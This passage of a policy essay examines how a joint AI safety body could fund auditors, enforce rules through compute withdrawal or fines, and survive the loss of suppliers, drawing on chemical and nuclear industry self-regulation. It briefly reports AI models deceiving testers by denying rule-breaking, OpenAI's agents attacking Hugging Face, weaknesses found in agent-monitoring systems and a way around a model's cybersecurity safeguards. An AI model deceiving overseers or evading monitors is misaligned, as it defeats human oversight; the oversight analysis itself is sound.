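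The body must also decide who pays the auditors it accredits. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to report what the developer wants to hear. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, each factory hired its own pollution auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

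The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show that central payment would be enough on its own. AI tests are also harder to repeat than pollution measurements. Still, the Standards Authority could adopt all the changes together cheaply. Developers would pay the Authority, which would assign a qualified auditor to each model and recheck a sample of the results. With only a handful of qualified auditors, it might have to rotate them instead of choosing at random.

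### Objections from Meta, open-model developers and civil society

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has questioned the need for new AI regulation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta could then be subject to rules that three competitors had written before it had a vote. It already accepts some common safeguards, since it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord on outside auditors. The founders could offer Meta membership before they adopt the first standards, and postpone any rule that affects only non-members until those developers have had a chance to vote.

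Companies that release open models also worry about the money and staff time that certification would take. Axios noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff for a complicated process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Basing fees on revenue would help with the charge but not with the staff time. The body could give small developers free test software and engineers to help them run it. One seat for open-model developers would let them get information and argue their case, but would give them little power to stop a rule. Any rule that treats open models more strictly should therefore also need the support of four of the six independent members.

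Critics outside the industry doubt that companies can police themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarised an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a similar argument and called for mid-sized countries to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said in The Information's report, as relayed by 李, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern, whether or not it can solve the problem.

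This criticism is largely right about expensive rules, such as limits on training, because voluntary members can leave when the rules become inconvenient. It's less convincing for incident forms and auditors' qualifications, which developers can agree on now and a regulator could later adopt. However, companies may point to their own body as a reason to delay legislation. They could reduce that risk by having the body expire after, say, three years unless it is placed under a government supervisor or its independent members publicly decide to renew it.

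Foreign governments may not wait to regulate frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia announced in November that it would create a frontier AI regulator able to impose "significant penalties", though the government hasn't yet defined which developers the law will cover. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes an international body modelled on the boards that set standards for global finance. He considers this realistic because the United States and China are unlikely to agree soon on a binding treaty about the pace of development. Hassabis said in December that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". Governments would have little reason to adopt standards from a body in which they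 had no voice, so the founders should invite foreign regulators to comment on drafts and nominate some of the independent members.

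## Making members comply

Members of a joint safety body will probably obey a burdensome rule only if outsiders check their work and violations are penalised. The American chemical industry tried a programme with neither, and participating companies reduced pollution no faster than others. By early December 2026, AI developers had admitted some outside evaluators but apparently had not agreed on any penalties. Withdrawing compute could be a useful penalty if an independent panel controls it and starts with mild measures, but it would have little effect on a developer that owns its chips.

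### A chemical industry code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989 to repair its industry's reputation. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided how much and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes, but it had never done so.

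King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this approach worked. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business, and measured how the result changed each year.

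Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In the simpler calculations they improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. Their estimate of the effect of membership then relied only on firms that joined or left during the study. The evidence that membership failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise both its membership and its progress even if the two were unrelated.

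King and Lenox suspected that some firms used the programme as cover. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, a polluter can join, do little, and still look respectable. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, added that the whole industry often suffers for one firm's failure, which weakens each firm's reason to prevent one. A trade association can also protect its members by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. The planned Standards Authority faces the same temptation, because its founders are also responding to an accident that damaged trust in their industry.

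The codes covered more than toxic emissions, but King and Lenox did not measure accidents. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox's study can't show whether the later version worked better.

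### Inspection in the nuclear industry

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO sends inspectors, including staff from other member companies, and monitors each plant's data between visits. When it finds a large enough gap, it gives the plant a written "area for improvement", according to ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Members help develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News that the process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

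INPO's inspectors report their conclusions directly to chief executives. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed this among the reasons for its success, along with confidential numerical grades, pressure from other companies and an effect on insurance rates. US law makes reactor operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, claims that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

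The regulator can act when this pressure fails. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The article credits the improvement to chief executives and tough private reviews, and explicitly not to government authority or penalties. King and Lenox instead emphasise the regulator. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two explanations are compatible, because an executive has more reason to take a private grade seriously if a regulator can close the plant.

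The evidence for INPO is weaker than its reputation suggests. Running time measures reliability more than safety, and companies would have wanted to increase it anyway because a plant that runs longer earns more. Every company joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Much of the praise also comes from within the industry. King and Lenox had a comparison group but studied only one programme.

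The two programmes also differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause. INPO had outside inspectors, a regulator's backing and members that shared liability. It also had far fewer members, 27 by the count on an undated NRC page, and they competed less because governments regulated their business. Inspection and the regulator probably mattered most, since they directly address members' failure to do what they promise. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no equivalent of the NRC, so an AI safety body should not copy INPO's confidential grades. INPO can keep its grades secret because a government agency inspects the same plants.

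### What AI developers have accepted

**Embedded evaluators.** In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. METR may then say what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

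SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, does not have this freedom. Its reviews are narrower, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic also decides which evaluators get access, although its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions, including that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

Six people may be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted their number to grow as models become more capable.

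A separate METR study shows how much redaction can matter. METR examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reported. The study's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the study was separate from the embedded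 team.

The narrower redaction rules for the embedded team are an improvement as written, but it's unclear how much difference they would make in a similar case, because the exception for model design might cover some of the same evidence.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. As reported, METR's access gives it the right to publish such a conclusion but no power to order a remedy.

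OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. That work was useful, but three weeks is less than the lasting access OpenAI promised.

Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism of companies that can end their access. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies". A reader commented that, according to a footnote, the companies could leave the process silently at any time. A joint safety body could require a member to announce when it ends an evaluator's access, and let the evaluator describe what it was examining at the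 time.

**Cross-testing.** Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a legally binding contract to test each other's models, but they don't appear to have signed it. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks in September. A South Korean report, SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, says that one person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before the July attack on Hugging Face, and that both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as continuing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal, but it is investment commentary that relies on a podcast's summary.

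OpenAI and Anthropic would each have tested the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the data. The contract would not have covered unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, so it would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model behind the July attack. Such tests can still find differences between the companies' models. According to Mint, the companies' 2025 exchange found that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests.

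A warning from a rival could put legal pressure on a developer even without a penalty clause. Musk argued that a company that released a model after such a warning would face "enormous" liability if something went wrong. Ehsan pointed out that this also discourages companies from signing, because a developer that refuses all outside tests never receives a warning. A safety body can reduce this problem by requiring tests of every member.

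Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

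The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but only "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. Each company apparently chooses its own auditor, the weakness that researchers corrected in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

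The accord is voluntary and appears to set no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would run some legal risk, but the commission would be punishing it for the false claim, not for having an unsafe model. State laws may be easier to enforce. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

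| Check | Promised | Done by early December 2026 | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Lasting access, publication without approval | Six METR staff have access | No published penalty for ending access |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Similar access | Three-week outside test of agent monitoring | No published penalty |
| Cross-testing by OpenAI and Anthropic | Proposed contract, apparently unsigned | One voluntary exchange in 2025 | Only if they sign the contract |
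| White House accord | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | Six companies signed and agreed on dates | Voluntary, though false claims carry legal risk |

### Steps for withdrawing compute

None of these checks specifies what happens to a developer that an evaluator catches breaking a rule. A joint safety body could respond by restricting the developer's compute, in five steps:

1. **Finding a breach.** An evaluator, employee or supplier reports a suspected breach of a listed rule. The developer has a few days to answer, and the supplier may isolate a dangerous workload in the meantime.
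2. **Confirming it.** An independent panel decides whether the breach happened, publishes its reasons and sets a deadline for repairs.
3. **Withholding new capacity.** If the developer misses the deadline, its suppliers stop delivering additional chips.
4. **Reducing existing capacity.** If it still refuses after perhaps 60 days, suppliers take away 5 per cent of its capacity each month, up to a limit that the panel has set in advance.
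5. **Restoring access.** The panel states from the beginning what will end the penalty, such as an evaluator's confirmation of the repair. Suppliers then restore the capacity within a week.

Withholding new chips can cost a growing developer as much as taking away old ones. Suppose it has a million GPUs and expects 50,000 more at the start of each month. If suppliers withhold three deliveries, it is short by 50,000 GPUs in the first month, 100,000 in the second and 150,000 in the third, or 300,000 GPU-months. It would lose the same amount if suppliers took away 10 per cent of its existing GPUs for three months. At the price Google pays SpaceX, either loss is about $2.5 billion. But when suppliers withhold only new deliveries, the developer can keep serving its current customers.

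The panel also has to restrict what the developer does with its remaining chips. Otherwise, the developer could switch chips from serving customers to continuing to train the model that worried the panel. Embedded evaluators could check the records of its training runs, which is one reason to embed evaluators before a dispute begins.

Every compute contract would need a clause requiring the supplier to carry out the panel's decisions, or the developer could rent more from another supplier. A joint refusal to supply carries the highest risk under US competition law, so suppliers would need legal authority before acting together. Paying subscribers filed a class action on 20 September over the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, SBS reported.

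### Fines, publicity and loss of insurance

A fine is simpler to impose than a compute restriction and harms customers less. To deter a breach, it must exceed the developer's gain divided by the probability of punishment. If skipping a test is worth $400 million and the developer has a one-in-four chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $1.6 billion, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its October rate. A private body would struggle to collect that much unless members had already paid a deposit, as in the bargaining model.

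A developer may also treat a fine as the price of breaking the rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for lateness. Those fines were small, so the findings are only loosely comparable to a billion-dollar penalty. Still, a developer that has paid a fine may keep running the unsafe model, whereas its losses from a compute restriction grow each month until it fixes the problem.

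Publicity requires no new legal power and can begin on the day the panel decides. It works best when customers or investors dislike what they learn, which is not certain in AI. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Anthropic's shares rose 38 per cent on their first day of trading two weeks later. The report did not accuse Anthropic of a breach and, as far as anyone knows, did not cause the rise. Still, investors may well welcome evidence that models are improving rapidly. The chemical association considered embarrassment its most effective means of pressure, but King and Lenox measured poor results.

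Loss of insurance can be a powerful penalty where a company can't operate without cover. An insurer can also raise its price gradually instead of choosing between doing nothing and a complete ban. But a developer as rich as Google could pay for most accidents itself, and insurers have little past data for estimating the cost of a severe one. A law could require cover for frontier models and make developers share the largest losses, as reactor operators do. Without such a law, insurance is better suited to smaller developers and to ordinary damage.

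| Penalty | Can a private body impose it? | Does it stop the danger? | Who else suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Only if members agree by contract | No | Mainly shareholders |
| Publicity | Yes, if evaluators may publish | Only if the developer gives in | Other developers, if the public blames them all |
| Loss of insurance | Only if insurers cooperate | Only if the developer needs cover | Customers who need an insured supplier |
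| Compute withdrawal | Only if suppliers have agreed and the law allows it | Partly, if evaluators can check the remaining chips | Customers, and suppliers that lose rent |

These differences suggest publicizing a breach first, then taking a fine from a deposit if the breach is already over, or restricting compute if the developer refuses to fix it.

### Objections to a compute penalty

The supplier may be a rival that gains when its tenant slows down. *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November Musk mocked Anthropic's fear of superintelligence, even though Anthropic was SpaceX's biggest customer. An independent panel, like the one proposed for compute contracts, would make the decision instead of Musk, who would keep that power under his own "harm humanity" condition.

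During a long penalty, the supplier could leave the withdrawn chips idle or lend them to independent safety researchers, while the developer continued to pay its usual fee minus any electricity saved. The supplier would then neither profit from the penalty nor lose much rent by carrying it out. Its own AI business would still benefit from a competitor's delay. The panel can't remove that advantage, but it can spread the cut in computing power across all of the developer's suppliers so that no single rival controls it.

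Customers have done nothing wrong, and some may run hospitals or emergency services on the developer's models. Withholding new chips before removing existing ones protects most customers. If the panel reduces existing capacity, it should set a minimum that the developer must keep for customers and take the cuts from training capacity. This makes the penalty milder, because the developer continues to earn money, but training is usually what the panel wants to stop. If the danger comes from the product that customers are using, the panel may have to restrict that product and give customers time to switch.

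The penalty also hurts developers that rent compute more than those that own it. Suppose one developer rents 80 per cent of its compute and another rents 10 per cent. If suppliers withdraw a fifth of what each rents, the first loses 16 per cent of its total compute and the second loses 2 per cent. Anthropic would therefore be much more exposed than Google. The panel could instead cut each developer's total compute by the same percentage. An owner would then have to switch off some of its own chips, and inspectors would check its power records. But the owner could still refuse. A larger deposit would give it a reason to obey, and if that was not enough, only a government could compel it.

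Finally, members may never use a penalty that they consider too harsh. Suppose a complete cut-off would cost a developer $10 billion, but suppliers would impose it after only one breach in 20. The developer's expected cost from a breach is then $500 million. If a delay in new chips would cost $1 billion and follow four breaches in five, the expected cost is $800 million, so the milder penalty deters more. The chemical association could punish members only by expelling them, and it never did. The founding documents could make the early steps more certain by having them take effect unless six of nine board members vote to cancel them, as with the emergency measures proposed for the board.

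Even a reliable penalty can backfire if developers hide accidents to avoid it. US aviation rules offer a partial solution: the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation. Similarly, an AI developer that reported its own breach within days could keep its full capacity while it fixed the problem, but one that concealed a breach would lose its next delivery of chips as soon as the panel confirmed the breach.

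## Keeping the body working when a supplier or member withdraws

A joint safety body should be able to lose any one supplier or member and still complete its essential tests and publish the results. A second compute supplier gives only limited protection, because suppliers often depend on the same chips. It also can't replace access to a model, which only the model's developer can give. Even if nobody withdraws, the body can end up softening its reports for fear that someone will.

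### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations*, a 1962 paper by the sociologist Richard Emerson, defines one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. A safety body depends more on a developer the more it wants what the developer controls, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere. A university lecture, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, gives the example of a professor who wants research funding from a foundation. The foundation has power over the professor even if it never makes a threat. A safety body is in a harder position than the professor because it also has to judge the companies that provide what it needs.

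A developer would also depend on the body if it needed the body's approval to sell its models, but a voluntary body has little such power. A reader of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Fear of losing a developer can keep a safety body quiet, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the body gains 3 units from publishing a criticism and would lose 20 if the developer stopped cooperating. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the developer will leave over the criticism, its expected loss is 4 units, so it does not publish, and outsiders see only a good working relationship. If the body finds other sources of money and compute that reduce the potential loss to 10 units, the expected loss falls to 2 and it publishes.

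Emerson described four ways for the weaker party to reduce an imbalance of power. It can need less, find alternatives, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives. For a safety body, this could mean keeping a cash reserve, renting computing power from a second supplier, persuading governments to require its tests, and agreeing on minimum terms with other evaluators so that developers can't switch to a more lenient one.

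### What the body needs from those it judges

| Need | Who can withdraw it | What stops | What fear may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members and donors | Salaries and contracts | Criticism of the largest payer |
| Compute | Cloud companies and developers | Large tests | The size of the projects that staff propose |
| Access to models | The developer alone | Tests of that model | Wording, redactions and comparisons |
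| Staff | Employers that pay more | Work that needs rare skills | Willingness to offend a future employer |
| Legal permission | Developers and governments | Tests that the terms of use or the law forbid | The choice of what to test |

METR has tried to limit its dependence on developers' money. According to its description of its funding, it relies on donations and a little public money, accepts no funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts that frontier developers' employees make or direct. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

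The planned Standards Authority would be more exposed if its members paid most of its costs, as Hassabis proposed. Accounting standards bodies have faced a similar risk. In 2001 the foundation behind international accounting standards asked Enron for a donation, and Enron wanted to know whether donating would give it access to the people who wrote the rules. After Enron collapsed, Congress funded the American accounting standards board through a compulsory levy on listed companies, so the board no longer had to ask them for donations.

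Money also limits whom a body can hire. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained METR's recruiting, especially given what AI companies were offering. A tester who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient, though it's hard to know how often this affects reports.

METR's access to models has improved. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's former parent organisation as saying that, to judge GPT-4's risks reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own further training of the model. METR had no formal commitments on access at the time. In the pilot of early 2026, four developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report.

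The developers could still redact non-public information. METR wrote that its reliance on good relationships had led it to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and to let companies leave silently. In some cases it also dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR's own admission that these relationships affected its work is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion.

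METR also relies on developers for free tokens, the units companies use to measure model use. In March 2026 a thief stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR was slow to notice partly because it wasn't paying, so there was no natural limit on spending. It showed its account of the theft to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. Readers can't tell whether these were harmless corrections.

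Many outside researchers lack even this much security. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warned that researchers acting in good faith risk breaking a company's rules and losing their accounts. Members of a safety body should promise in the founding contract not to sue its testers or close their accounts for authorised work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

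In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to that amount. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

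The promise was too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have provided only 1 to 2 per cent until the day it disbanded the team and still have been on schedule.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had problems getting compute from the start.

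The team published a paper in December 2023, but one source said the shortage kept it from pursuing its larger ideas. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, criticised OpenAI publicly only after he resigned.

The team was part of OpenAI, so its case is only partly comparable to that of a joint body, which can sign a contract with its supplier. That contract should state the number and type of chips, the delivery dates and who decides whether the supplier has delivered. An accountant can check a promise such as "One thousand GPUs of the generation you use for your own training, from 1 March, for 36 months".

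### The US order of June 2026

A government can cut off a model even if its developer wants to cooperate. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 publicly three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

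The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of sorting customers by nationality, but older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

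It is unclear whether outside evaluators kept any access. A safety body with an international staff would be vulnerable to such an order because some of its testers could suddenly lose the right to use a model. American testers might also lose access if the developer disabled the model for everyone. METR's security rules now classify models under government restrictions with unreleased models.

The government issued the order because it was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Finding such weaknesses is part of a safety body's job. If a government can shut down a product over a report of one, developers will want more control over what the body tells governments, and the body may hesitate before reporting. The department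 that blocked the model also houses CAISI, the government's testing unit, so a body that relied on CAISI for help would depend on that department.

### The sale of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, is useful to rivals because it has been neutral. More than 18 million people use it to share over three million models, regardless of who built them or which chips they run on. A safety body might use it to publish tests and obtain open models. In January 2026 its executives told the Financial Times that its strength came from neutrality, and the newspaper put the company's value at $7 billion. At about that time, according to Gizmodo, it turned down an investment from Nvidia. About eight months later it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion.

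In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. By late October, the Justice Department had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are not evidence of wrongdoing. The sale had not closed by then, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

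Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, assured users that almost everything the company makes is open source, so they can copy the code and continue without the company if they are unhappy. SiliconANGLE considered this a stronger safeguard than any promise, because Nvidia had paid for trust and reach that it would lose if it favoured its own products. The argument is convincing for an obvious change, such as banning a rival's models, but weaker for the gradual neglect of rival hardware that some analysts and developers fear. Copying the code also doesn't give users Hugging Face's audience or the money to store millions of models.

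A safety body can't assume that a neutral supplier will stay neutral, even if the supplier's managers sincerely intend it to. The body should keep its own copies of its tests and results, and its contracts with the supplier should bind anyone who buys the supplier.

### What a second supplier adds

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in any year that a compute supplier will stop supplying the body, whether through an accident, bankruptcy or a decision to leave. If the body has two such suppliers and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

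Now suppose 20 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both suppliers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each supplier's 10 per cent risk then consists of 2 points of shared risk and 8 points of its own. The chance of losing both is approximately

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264

or 2.6 per cent. The second supplier still reduces the risk of a complete loss, but by a factor of about four instead of ten. A third supplier with the same weaknesses would bring the risk down only to about 2.1 per cent, because it would do nothing about the shared 2 per cent.

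Adding a second supplier also makes it more likely that the body will lose a supplier. The chance of losing at least one is the sum of the separate chances minus the chance of losing both, or 17.4 per cent in this example.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing both in a year | Chance of losing at least one in a year | Chance of losing both in the same year at least once in ten years |
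|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 17.4% | 23% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 14.8% | 42% |
| 100%, equivalent to one supplier | 10% | 10% | 65% |

The body must be able to run its essential tests on one supplier's GPUs if the other withdraws. Suppose it normally uses 1,000 GPUs, and its essential tests need 600. If it rents 500 from each of two suppliers, losing either one leaves it 100 short for those tests. Renting 600 from each would let it continue them. The extra 200 GPUs would cost about $20 million a year at the price Google pays SpaceX.

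### Causes that suppliers share

A body that hires two cloud suppliers may find its work on one site. This could happen with Google and SpaceX, because Google rents GPUs from SpaceX. Suppliers are also connected through ownership. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's competition authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Even separate sites can fail together if they run the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

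Most clouds depend on Nvidia for chips. According to Kirkwood, Nvidia acknowledged that it favours customers it expects to put chips to use quickly, so a safety body that needs chips only for occasional tests could wait a long time. A fault in Nvidia's chips or software could also affect several clouds at once. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but the body would have to judge both companies. AMD doesn't build frontier models, so it would have less of a conflict of interest, but the body would have to adapt its tests to AMD's hardware. The body might still rely on Nvidia for software, because in December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source program helps run supercomputers.

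Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so switching chip designers usually doesn't change the manufacturer. An earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan would stop new deliveries but wouldn't switch off chips already running. The body would be in trouble mainly if a supplier gave notice of withdrawal during the disruption, because replacements could take years instead of months.

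| Layer | Apparent alternatives | What they may share | When the body notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Google and SpaceX | A site, or software | Within minutes |
| Chip designer | Two clouds that use Nvidia | Chips, software and a place in Nvidia's queue | Within hours for a software fault, months for a shortage |
| Chip factory | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | TSMC | When it needs replacements |

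The 20 per cent in the calculation is an illustration, and the true share depends on the disruption the body is planning for. Two clouds in different states may be nearly independent in a one-day outage, but not in a two-year chip shortage. The body should ask each supplier where its machines are, who owns them and whose chips they use, and require it to report changes.

Adding a second cloud provider does not reduce a body's dependence on a model's developer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all resell Claude, but a body that used all three would still depend on Anthropic and on the government that regulates Anthropic.

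### What the remedies cost

The table compares five ways to make the body less dependent, assuming it spends $100 million a year on 1,000 GPUs and $50 million on staff and other costs.

| Remedy | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $3.75 billion, if the body spends 4 per cent of it a year | Computing needs may grow faster than the fund |
| Prepaid capacity | $100 million in advance for each year | The supplier may go bankrupt or refuse to perform |
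| Two suppliers | $20 million a year, plus duplicate engineering | Shared causes, and more places to protect |
| Notice longer than replacement time | A higher fee | No help against a sudden failure or a government order |
| Public funding | Up to $150 million a year from taxpayers | Politicians can cut it, and may also want to influence findings |

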